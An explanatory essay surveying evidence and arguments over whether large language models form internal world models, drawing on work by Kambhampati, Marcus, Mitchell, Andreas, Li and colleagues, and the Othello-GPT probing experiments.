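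They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies with something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

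Bender and Koller asked the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly, so practical failure is no longer good evidence that they lack meaning. The argument also applies strictly only to systems trained just to predict text. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning from photographs, from texts labelled with how they relate to each other, or from computer code that comes with tests of what it should do. Chatbots get some information of this kind in post-training, so the argument doesn't strictly cover them.

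Sutskever called text a projection of the world and thought a good enough predictor could recover the world from it. Bender and Koller call it a projection of what speakers intend, and they think it hopeless to recover those intentions without some way of testing guesses about them. Their claim is about the link between words and things, and a system could lack that link but still be well organised inside. With enough messages, the octopus in their thought experiment might work out that doubling the stretches of rope supporting a load halves the pull needed to lift it, without knowing what a rope is. Someone who asks a chatbot about pulleys already knows what a rope is, and mostly needs the relations between ropes, loads and forces to be right.

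### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) grants that language models contain a great deal of knowledge, but describes how they use it as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone put into it, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many texts. It can therefore write new passages, but can't be relied on to reproduce existing ones. Kambhampati compares the difficulty of testing such a system to that of asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may once have learned from the answer how a candidate reasons, but now they mostly learn who has practised interview questions.

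To separate recall from planning, Kambhampati's group used Blocksworld, a standard test in which a program plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. They also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the objects and actions but leaves the problems otherwise identical. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the disguised version because they work from the stated rules. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, report that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 original problems but only 1 of the 600 disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 587 of the original problems and 317 of the disguised ones.

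The results for o1-preview are hard for either side to explain. The model solved 317 disguised problems, which it could hardly have done by only recalling solutions about blocks. But changing the names cut its successes by almost half, which would not have happened if it were working purely from the rules. People might also make more mistakes with unfamiliar names, though probably not that many more.

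Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the improvement to developers compiling reasoning into retrieval. Training rewards the attempts that a program finds correct, so a model tends to produce on its first try an answer that used to take trial and error. This would explain why the gains run out on larger versions of the same problem, such as multiplication with more digits. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave reasoning models unsolvable planning problems, the models confidently produced impossible plans, with elaborate justifications.

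*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025) adds evidence from simulated household and shopping tasks. The prompts included worked examples with written reasoning, but the content of the reasoning made little difference. Success depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the new task.

Kambhampati also distinguishes knowing about a subject from assembling that knowledge into a plan that works. A wedding plan can look complete even if two of its events need the same room at the same hour, and nobody will notice the conflict until they try to carry it out. A general explanation of pulleys can look complete in the same way. But the force in a particular rig depends on how its parts interact, so a fluent answer is more likely to be wrong about that force than about pulleys in general.

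### Losing track of the board

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) that language models lack world models. He defines a world model as an internal record of some set of things that is "persistent, stable, updatable" and preferably current. Even an ant has one by this definition, since it keeps track of its position as it wanders and can then head straight home. Alan Turing's 1949 chess program also had one, a representation of the board that it updated after every move.

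Language models have no such component by design, and Marcus argued that none emerges in training. A language model can recite the usual chess openings, which appear in thousands of texts, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, and the language models of the time began to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, a newer reasoning model, to play an illegal move in as few as four moves.

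An illegal move is better evidence than a bad one, because a player who knew the rules and was tracking the board would not consider it. Marcus also pointed out that nobody can look inside a language model and find the place that stores all its information about a particular person, as they could in a database. The tags that link Alice to Paris and Bob to Bangkok are a small exception, since swapping them swapped the answers. But that experiment used short, simple texts, so it doesn't resolve Marcus's doubts about records that have to last through a whole game or a long conversation.

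### One subtraction, many rules

Melanie Mitchell suggests in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that language models may produce correct answers using a "bag of heuristics" instead of compact models of their subjects. These rules can contradict each other and still give the right output almost every time. Researchers have reported such rules in a network trained on the board game Othello, but the most detailed evidence from ordinary language models concerns arithmetic.

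Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four general language models, including the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it isn't given the separate digits that a child would use to subtract column by column.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers replaced one component's activations with those from a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama 3, a few attention units bring the two numbers and the minus sign together. Neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of particular answers. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get the sums right.

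Each of these neurons responds to a narrow pattern. One responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of the numbers in that range. A rough estimate is enough for this, just as a person can see at a glance that 226 − 68 is around 160. The neurons' effects add up, so none of them has to pick out the exact answer, 158, by itself. The table shows a simplified version, in which each rule gives one point to every answer that fits it. The first rule is real, and the others are invented to show the principle.

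| Rule that applies to 226 − 68 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both numbers are even, so the result is even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The numbers end in 6 and 8, so the result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The numbers are in the 220s and the 60s, so the result is between 151 and 169 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
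| Total | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The correct answer gets the highest total even though no single rule computes it. In the real network, the neurons add different amounts, and some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. To check that the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell more on sums that fitted the rule than on sums that didn't. It didn't fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer. Switching off neurons of every type that applied to a given sum lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia, a language model whose developers saved copies of it throughout training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers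 examined, so the rules had not replaced an earlier, more orderly method.

The researchers also looked at sums that the smaller Llama 3 got wrong. Slightly more rules applied to these than to the sums it got right, but together they gave the right answer less support. The researchers had expected to find that too few rules applied.

These results are about language models that answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out the arithmetic column by column, and a chatbot can use a calculator. Nikankin and colleagues add that language models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

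### Good directions from an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examines how a system can perform almost perfectly without a coherent model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, whose street map they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each route gave a starting point and a destination, then a list of compass directions such as "east" and "north". The transformers learned only to predict the next item and never saw a map.

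The researchers took starting points and destinations from records of real taxi rides and generated the routes between them in three ways. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random. All three networks gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

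Two common checks suggested that the networks had learned the map. The next turn they predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. But a network can pass the first check without any internal model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. The check may not distinguish two different boards until a column fills up, which can take hundreds of moves.

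They therefore designed two tests of longer continuations. A situation here is an intersection together with a destination. A network has recovered the map if, after every route leading to a situation, it accepts all the legal continuations from that situation and no others. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each turn in it a probability above 1%.

The compression test takes two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. It should, because the streets ahead do not depend on how the driver got there. The distinction test takes two different situations and looks for continuations that are legal in one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that appear in the network's behaviour, and precision is the share of the differences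 in its behaviour that are real.

| Routes in training | Legal next turns | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction, recall | Distinction, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random wanderings | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The two networks trained on efficient routes did badly on both tests. The one trained on random routes told places apart almost perfectly, but when two routes led to the same place, it accepted different continuations half the time.

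Vafa and colleagues then sent the networks on detours by sometimes replacing the turn a network chose with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of this at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* mistakenly describes the 1% as the share of streets blocked. Routes in the shortest-path network's training data were about 40 items long on average, so at the 1% rate roughly one trip in three would have had a detour. The 30-point fall suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make the network's route invalid.

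The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by a network's directions. Their method used real streets and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets labelled as running north-west that headed east, and streets that would have to pass above others. Occasional slips could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes as often as the network made them, the map was much closer to the real one.

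The impossible map comes from the network trained on random wanderings, which handled detours best. When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, 99% of its routes were still valid, and when the chance was 75%, 74% were. A network can therefore have an incoherent map and still produce valid routes after most detours, if its training included enough unusual turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues settled who sat where, GPT-4 always gave the right answer. The compression test used different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 21% on it, and the best of the eight models scored 53%. So a language model can solve every puzzle in a set without consistently tracking which possibilities remain.

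### Why a network can afford so many rules

Children learn to subtract with the column method rather than thousands of separate rules because the method is short enough to remember and work through slowly with a pencil. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* suggests that people form general models because they have little working memory, think slowly, have limited energy, and live in surroundings that keep changing. A network with billions of weights has far more room for special cases than a person does.

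The argument that training favours compression is still partly right. There are about half a million subtractions between whole numbers up to 1,000 that don't give a negative answer, and Llama 3 handles them with about 3,200 important neurons, which is much more compact than a list of answers. But it doesn't compress them as much as the column method does. One likely reason is that all the neurons in a layer work at once, while borrowing has to happen one column after another, and the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to produce its answer.

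The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, thinks that people also economise in the models they use. He and his colleagues are testing the hypothesis that people build a small model for each problem out of fragments of earlier ones, including only what seems relevant, rather than carrying around one large model of the world. To judge how strong a canoeist is from a few race results, someone might consider only strength and effort. If they then heard that the canoeist had a stomach virus, they would add illness to the model.

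In a prototype built by Tenenbaum's group, a language model suggests the relevant factors and turns the description into a short program, which separate software runs to calculate what is likely. In an earlier experiment, a language model turned descriptions of blocks on a table into simulations. The simulations predicted which blocks people thought would fall if someone bumped the table, and did so almost as well as a similar method that used pictures.

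Tenenbaum thinks that brains are built to model the world from the start, and that language extends this ability. Mice move around and handle objects with no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. AI companies have instead trained networks on text and hoped that models of the world would emerge, which Tenenbaum thinks explains the networks' uneven abilities. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

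We would expect uneven scores from a bag of heuristics, but the scores don't show what mechanism produced them. Tenenbaum's argument is mainly about how best to build a thinking machine. The prototype even gives some support to the opposing view, because a language model that can write a suitable small program for a new situation has captured much of how that situation works.

### Whether enough rules amount to a model

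People use heuristics too, as Mitchell accepts and as Hegarty's students did with the gears, so finding heuristics in a language model doesn't show that it has only heuristics. The important question is whether it has another way to reach an answer when a rule fails. If three gears all touch each other, the rule that neighbours turn in opposite directions gives contradictory answers, but someone who goes back to imagining the gears can see that they will jam.

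A large enough set of rules might also work as well as a model. For example, if some neurons narrow an answer down to ten consecutive numbers and others identify its last digit, together they always give the exact answer, so they amount to a general method. Llama 3 falls short of this partly because its neurons sometimes fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern. Better training might fix that, but the network might still need new rules for larger numbers, whereas the column method taught in schools works for numbers of any length.

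The Manhattan networks may also be a poor guide to chatbots, because they learned a single task from a single kind of data. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, training on one task gives a network no reason to recover the hidden variables behind its data, but training on many varied tasks can give it one. The network trained on random wanderings did much better than the one trained on shortest paths. This fits the theory, because its routes were more varied, but it also had about forty times as much training data. The objection applies less to the experiments on arithmetic and seating puzzles, which used general language models, although much weaker ones than today's.

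### How the critics have responded to 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results "extraordinarily impressive" and said he had not necessarily expected to live to see one of them solved. He also argued that language models can prove difficult statements, not just find counterexamples. A language model can't have retrieved these solutions whole from its training text, because nobody had found them yet.

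Kambhampati and Mitchell had answered a similar challenge in July, after an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati says "We are in wondrous times" but still thinks that language models work by approximate retrieval. He now places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He says a reasoning model combines steps like those it has seen, and does this best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results during training. He compares the steps it writes out to someone mumbling to jog their memory. Mitchell agrees that reasoning models work, but wants them to be right for the right reasons, so that people can also trust them where answers are hard to check.

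Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the company's reasoning model reasons as a human would. In 2025, Apple researchers had reported some well-known failures, which he attributed to a training quirk that OpenAI's models no longer have. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in older or smaller language models may not occur in the newest ones.

Marcus has changed position more. In 2025 he wrote that language models never form proper world models of anything. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that OpenAI's new language model creates and uses explicit world models. GPT-6 Astra had scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles in unfamiliar settings, and 99% with different supporting software. While playing, it wrote compact notes on where things were and what each control did. Marcus finds this vindicating, because he had argued for years that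 AI needs symbolic models, and he now asks how robust the ability is. The notes are text that GPT-6 Astra writes, so we can't tell from them whether its activations contain a similar model. But they give it a record that it can keep and update, which he had said was missing.

When OpenAI released many more mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence. He wrote that it might instead have no wider ability and owe its success to artificial training data and to Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. He complained that OpenAI had published too little about its method for anyone to tell.

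As the retrieval account has expanded to cover these results, it has become harder to test. If retrieval includes building a new proof out of familiar steps, it is no longer clear how retrieval differs from what a mathematician does. The account still predicts that language models will be most reliable where a program could check their answers during training. For example, a program can check the force needed to lift a load with a given set of pulleys more easily than it can check whether a paragraph about why pulleys work will help a learner with the next set.

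## The view that internal models come in degrees

The networks that gave directions around Manhattan usually had a record of the current intersection but no coherent map, so both sides can cite them. Whether such a network "has a model" of Manhattan depends on what a model has to do, and some researchers think the question is unclear until someone specifies which questions the network must be able to answer with it.

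People use the term "world model" loosely. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a world model usually predicts the next state and the reward, so the system can plan by simulating the results of its actions. But people also apply the term to programs that generate realistic video without modeling actions. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), requires only that a model's internal state preserve the answers to relevant questions, not every detail of what it models. Craik had said much the same about mental models.

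### Four models of the solar system

Andreas, who argued that predicting a story means inferring the state of its world, also ranks models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as his example. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes four levels of this ranking.

| Model | What it holds | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Answers to a fixed list of questions | Any question on the list | Any other question |
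| Map | The planets' sizes and distances from the Sun | How much farther out is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will Mercury be tomorrow? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with a crank | Planets on moving arms | When will the planets next line up? | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| Simulator | Masses, positions, velocities and the law of gravity | What if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Questions about anything it leaves out, such as the weather on Mars |

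A map does much more than a list. Its eight distances are enough to compare any of 28 pairs of planets, without anyone writing those answers down in advance. An orrery adds movement, but its gears fix the shape and size of each orbit. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, someone would have to take it apart, calculate the new orbits and rebuild it. With a simulator, they would only have to change some numbers. If the Sun suddenly became 5% heavier, the simulator would show Earth moving into a tighter, oval orbit, with a year of about 332 days. But a simulator needs far more calculation, and each question takes more work to set up.

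Andreas therefore treats being a model as a matter of degree. It depends on which questions the model can be used to answer and how much work it leaves to the user. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* points out that a model inside a network also needs something to act as its user, and that scientists don't understand well what fills that role. Language models may have failed to use the word grids they represented because nothing in the network could read them.

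Models of a pulley hoist also come in degrees. A labelled diagram is a map that a learner can use to count the stretches of rope. A toy hoist is more like an orrery, because pulling its rope shows how far the load rises. A learner who asks what adding a third pulley would do needs something closer to a simulator.

In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they produce ordinary text, and somewhat higher when they can write out their working or use tools. One of his reasons was that researchers could edit a language model to represent Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, but its representation of Google did not change to match. He compared this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere. Language models have improved a great deal since then. The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote about what each control did in an unfamiliar game would count as at least an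 orrery, since they predict the results of actions. They also fit Andreas's view that models rank higher when they can write out their working.

### A definition that researchers can test

The ladder doesn't include criteria for finding a model inside a network, but *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers some based on probes and interventions.

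They start with a world W. An observation function α turns the state of the world into input data X, and a network f turns the input into an output Y. They cut the network at a middle layer, whose activations they call Z. The first part, f₁, turns X into Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into Y. The whole network applies f₁ and then f₂, which is written f = f₂∘f₁.

The middle layer contains a model M of the world if two routes from the world to M always agree:

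φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here w is a state of the world, φ₁ simplifies it into M, and g reads M from the activations. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might steer by camera. Someone looks at the living room and marks the robot's position on a floor plan. Meanwhile, the camera takes a picture, the first part of the network processes it, and a probe reads a position from the activations. If the two positions match wherever the robot goes, the network contains a model of the robot's position.

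Both φ₁ and g have to be simple, by a standard that the researchers set in advance. Otherwise almost any network would qualify, because a powerful enough probe could compute the position from the picture by itself. Researchers often restrict g to a weighted sum of the activations. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, Li and colleagues suggest using functions that a person can understand for φ₁, and admit that this is vague.

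Li and colleagues then add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A model is "learned" only if no function as simple as g can read it directly from the input. If the camera printed the robot's coordinates in the corner of each picture, finding them in the activations would reveal nothing about the network. By this standard, they note, Gurnee and Tegmark's maps may not count as learned. Barenholtz later tested this doubt with word vectors. Another check is to replace f₁ with a random function. If a probe as simple as g can also recover M from that function's output, there is little reason to credit f₁ with the model.

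A model is "emergent" if no simple function can compute it from the output either. A network trained to report the robot's position has to contain that position somewhere, so finding it there would not be surprising.

Finally, the model should be causal. In the strictest version, M alone determines the output, so that f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) for some function φ₂. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for small networks that do arithmetic, but don't expect it of ChatGPT. Their weaker version requires M to determine only some aspect A of the output. If h is the function that picks out this aspect, the condition is

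h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect also has to vary, because any model could "determine" something that never changes.

An internal model may meet these conditions for only some inputs. Li and colleagues call such a model "local". Their example comes from language models that tracked beakers of liquid, because there was no evidence that the same representation explained how they handled other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

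### One neuron for a reviewer's mood

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activity showed whether the review was positive or negative. Li and colleagues use this neuron as their worked example.

| Symbol | Robot vacuum cleaner | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | The living room | The reviewers and their feelings |
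| α, observation | The camera | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X, input | The picture | The text of the review |
| Z, activations | The middle layer | The activity of all the neurons |
| M, the model | A position on the floor plan | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁, from W to M | Marking the position on the plan | A person's judgment of the sentiment |
| g, from Z to M | A probe | Reading one neuron |
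| Y, output | Signals to the motors | The next character |
| A, aspect of the output | The robot's motion | The sentiment of the text it writes |

The neuron plausibly meets the condition for being learned. Since g takes one neuron as input, the equally simple function on the input text would take one character, and no single character reveals a reviewer's mood. But a weighted count of words such as "awful" and "love" would predict the mood much better, so whether the neuron meets the condition depends on what counts as equally simple. The model also looks emergent, because the next character reveals little about the mood either.

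To test whether the internal model was causal, the researchers fixed the neuron's value while the network wrote. People judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron doesn't usually determine the next character, so the internal model is causal only in the weaker sense. Later work cast doubt on the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues consider those results unclear.

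So a network can meet the criteria with a model that consists of one number and answers one question. That number doesn't show what the reviewer disliked, or how they would feel about a refund. The criteria test only whether a model is present, not how much it can do, which Andreas's ladder measures.

The criteria also cover only states of the world, not how actions change them, which Li and colleagues left to future work. A language model could meet all the criteria with an accurate record of which rope runs over which pulley, without being able to work out what happens when someone pulls a rope. The tic-tac-toe program that looks up its moves could also meet them if it first had to work out the board from the sequence of moves.

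### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a system connects, and look for each kind inside language models.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in various languages. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge.

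Beckmann and Queloz use the term "state-of-the-world understanding" for connecting concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also includes tracking facts that change, such as the positions of pieces in a game.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Their main example comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small transformer to add numbers on a loop of 113, as a clock adds hours on a loop of 12. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This improvement happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

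The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turned a into the angle 2πka/113, did the same for b, and combined them using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Leaving aside how much weight it gave each part, it then scored every possible answer c by

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine is highest when c is the right answer, and it accounts for wrapping round the loop automatically. But a single value of k barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13. With k = 1, 13 scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. With k = 20, the score for 14 drops to 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both values of k gives 13 a total of 2, against 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. The network combined five values of k in this way.

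This method works for every sum on the loop, unlike the patchy rules that Llama 3 used for subtraction. The result shows that training can turn memorised examples into a principle. But the network was tiny and learned nothing else, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot has formed such a principle for pulleys.

Beckmann and Queloz think full-size language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and shortcuts to general principles, which run in parallel with little central control. They cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering questions from memory, but left logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text largely intact.

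In such a mixture, a worse mechanism can determine the answer even when a good one is present. Researchers found a part of one language model that handled the logic of arguments correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its content was absurd, such as one concluding that some apples are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz infer that even success across a wide range of cases can't show whether a language model is using a principle or many shortcuts. They therefore think a language model deserves less trust than a person who explains many things with a few principles.

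They also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from the "fluid" ability to find a new principle on the spot. They judged language models weak in fluid ability because the models struggled with the ARC puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken that judgment, although the results don't show how the model found the rules.

### A minimal standard and two stricter ones

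In the philosophical accounts that Millière and Buckner review, a representation must carry information, which probes test, and be used, which interventions test. It must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. Responding to a bee is a mistake only if the state's job is to detect flies. Training might give a network's activations such a job. On one account that Millière and Buckner discuss, training to predict text is not enough to give activations the job of representing the world, but post-training that rewards factual accuracy could be.

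They suggest a way to check for mistakes of this kind. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural, then shift the activations towards singular. If the model then writes a singular verb, a false internal record probably caused the error. In principle, the same test could show whether a language model miscounted the ropes or counted them correctly and applied a false rule.

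Their minimal definition of a world model requires that the relations among a system's internal states mirror those among things in the world, and that the system's success depend on that match. They think a network trained on the board game Othello appears to meet this definition, but they say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models meet it for the real world.

Some researchers define internal models more strictly. They may require the model to be coherent across its whole subject, which would exclude the impossible map of Manhattan. They may also require the system to run the model "offline", trying out possibilities before it acts, as Craik's animal does. Millière and Buckner leave open how strict the definition should be.

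### Objections from both sides

One complaint is that a graded answer avoids the dispute. People can use an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, to answer questions about planets, but nobody thinks it knows anything about them. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to treating language models as agents rather than as models. They were replying to Yildirim and Paul, whose work Millière and Buckner used for their minimal definition. If Goddu, Noë and Thompson are right, a language model could reach the highest level on Andreas's scale and still know nothing.

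Some philosophers who are more sympathetic to language models also want a definite answer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take five conditions from existing theories of representation. Internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five conditions and therefore represent the world. They leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, and they mention but do not pursue the possibility that there is no fact of the matter.

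These objections are stronger against the view as a theory of minds than as a guide to trusting answers. A learner can use an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, to predict an eclipse without deciding whether the device knows anything, but they do need to know which questions it gives wrong answers to.

Sceptics can also object that the criteria are too weak, and Li and colleagues themselves call them "relatively weak". The criteria leave out actions. They also allow approximate matches, so a network that relies largely on heuristics can pass. But stricter criteria exclude too much. Most people would fail a test of complete coherence, including the novices who gave contradictory explanations of a drying towel and a drying puddle. A simple probe can also miss a representation that exists. Andreas points out that a language model might represent the heads of American companies separately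 from the heads of foreign ones, and a probe looking for a single relation would then do badly.

### Where the views predict different results

The disagreement matters most where it leads to different predictions, and there are four such points.

One question is whether a language model uses the states it represents. If it answers from an internal model, then changing its record of one rope should change the force, the length of rope to pull and the explanation together. If it relies on many rules, some of these answers will stay the same because they depend on cues in the wording. Andreas reports that probes and answers often disagree. A probe sometimes finds the right fact when the language model answers wrongly, and sometimes can't find a fact that the language model gets right.

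The views also predict different results on new problems. A language model that simulates ropes and loads would handle hoists that no textbook describes, so its accuracy should fall only gradually as problems become less familiar. If it relies on narrow rules, accuracy should fall more abruptly on problems unlike its training examples. On the graded view, where accuracy falls depends on the subject and the kind of question. A language model with map-like knowledge could make a comparison it had never seen, but it would struggle to predict the effect of moving a pulley.

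A third point is whether a system explains and calculates from the same internal model. A person who works from one mental model of a hoist should make matching mistakes when explaining it and when calculating the force. A language model might learn its explanations from textbook prose and its calculations from worked problems, and use largely separate mechanisms for each. It could then explain a principle correctly but violate it in the calculation that follows.

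The views differ less sharply on whether a language model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A system that can run an internal model can check its first answer against it, as when someone imagines three gears, each touching the other two, and sees that they will jam. A system that has only rules might be most confident when a question looks familiar, even if the familiar answer doesn't apply. But people with good mental models still overrate them, and a language model could learn rules about which questions are hard. The predicted difference is also hard to test. Millière and Buckner cite an argument that all three main ways of measuring a language model's confidence are unreliable: asking it, repeating the question to see if the answer changes, and reading the probabilities it gives to words.

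## Whether a represented state is used: the evidence from board games

To test whether a system uses the states it represents, researchers need to change one part of a state and know exactly which answers should change as a result. That is hard for a subject like pulleys but easy for a board game, where the rules determine what follows from every position. The best-known experiments use Othello. People who think language models have internal models cite these experiments, and so do people who think language models rely on narrow rules.

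### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Four discs fill the centre at the start, which leaves 60 squares to play. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can flip discs on the far side of the board, it is hard to work out the state of the board from a list of moves.

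In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights, only to predict the next move in a game of Othello. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list such as "E3, D3, C4". The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

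It had not memorised the games. The researchers trained another network on games that never began with one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Kenneth Li, who led the study, explains the next step with a story about a crow in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). The crow sits outside a window where two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many games it starts calling out legal moves too. It may have learned only patterns in the calls. Then someone finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. The seeds stand for the model's internal representation of the board, which researchers look for with probes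 and change with interventions.

### When the probe does the work

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to read from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

As with the robot vacuum cleaner, a powerful enough probe could work out the state itself, here by applying the rules of Othello to the moves recorded in the activations. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which still passes on some information about the moves. That probe's error rate was 26.2%, so the probes could not get the board from the moves alone, and training the network must have added something to the activations.

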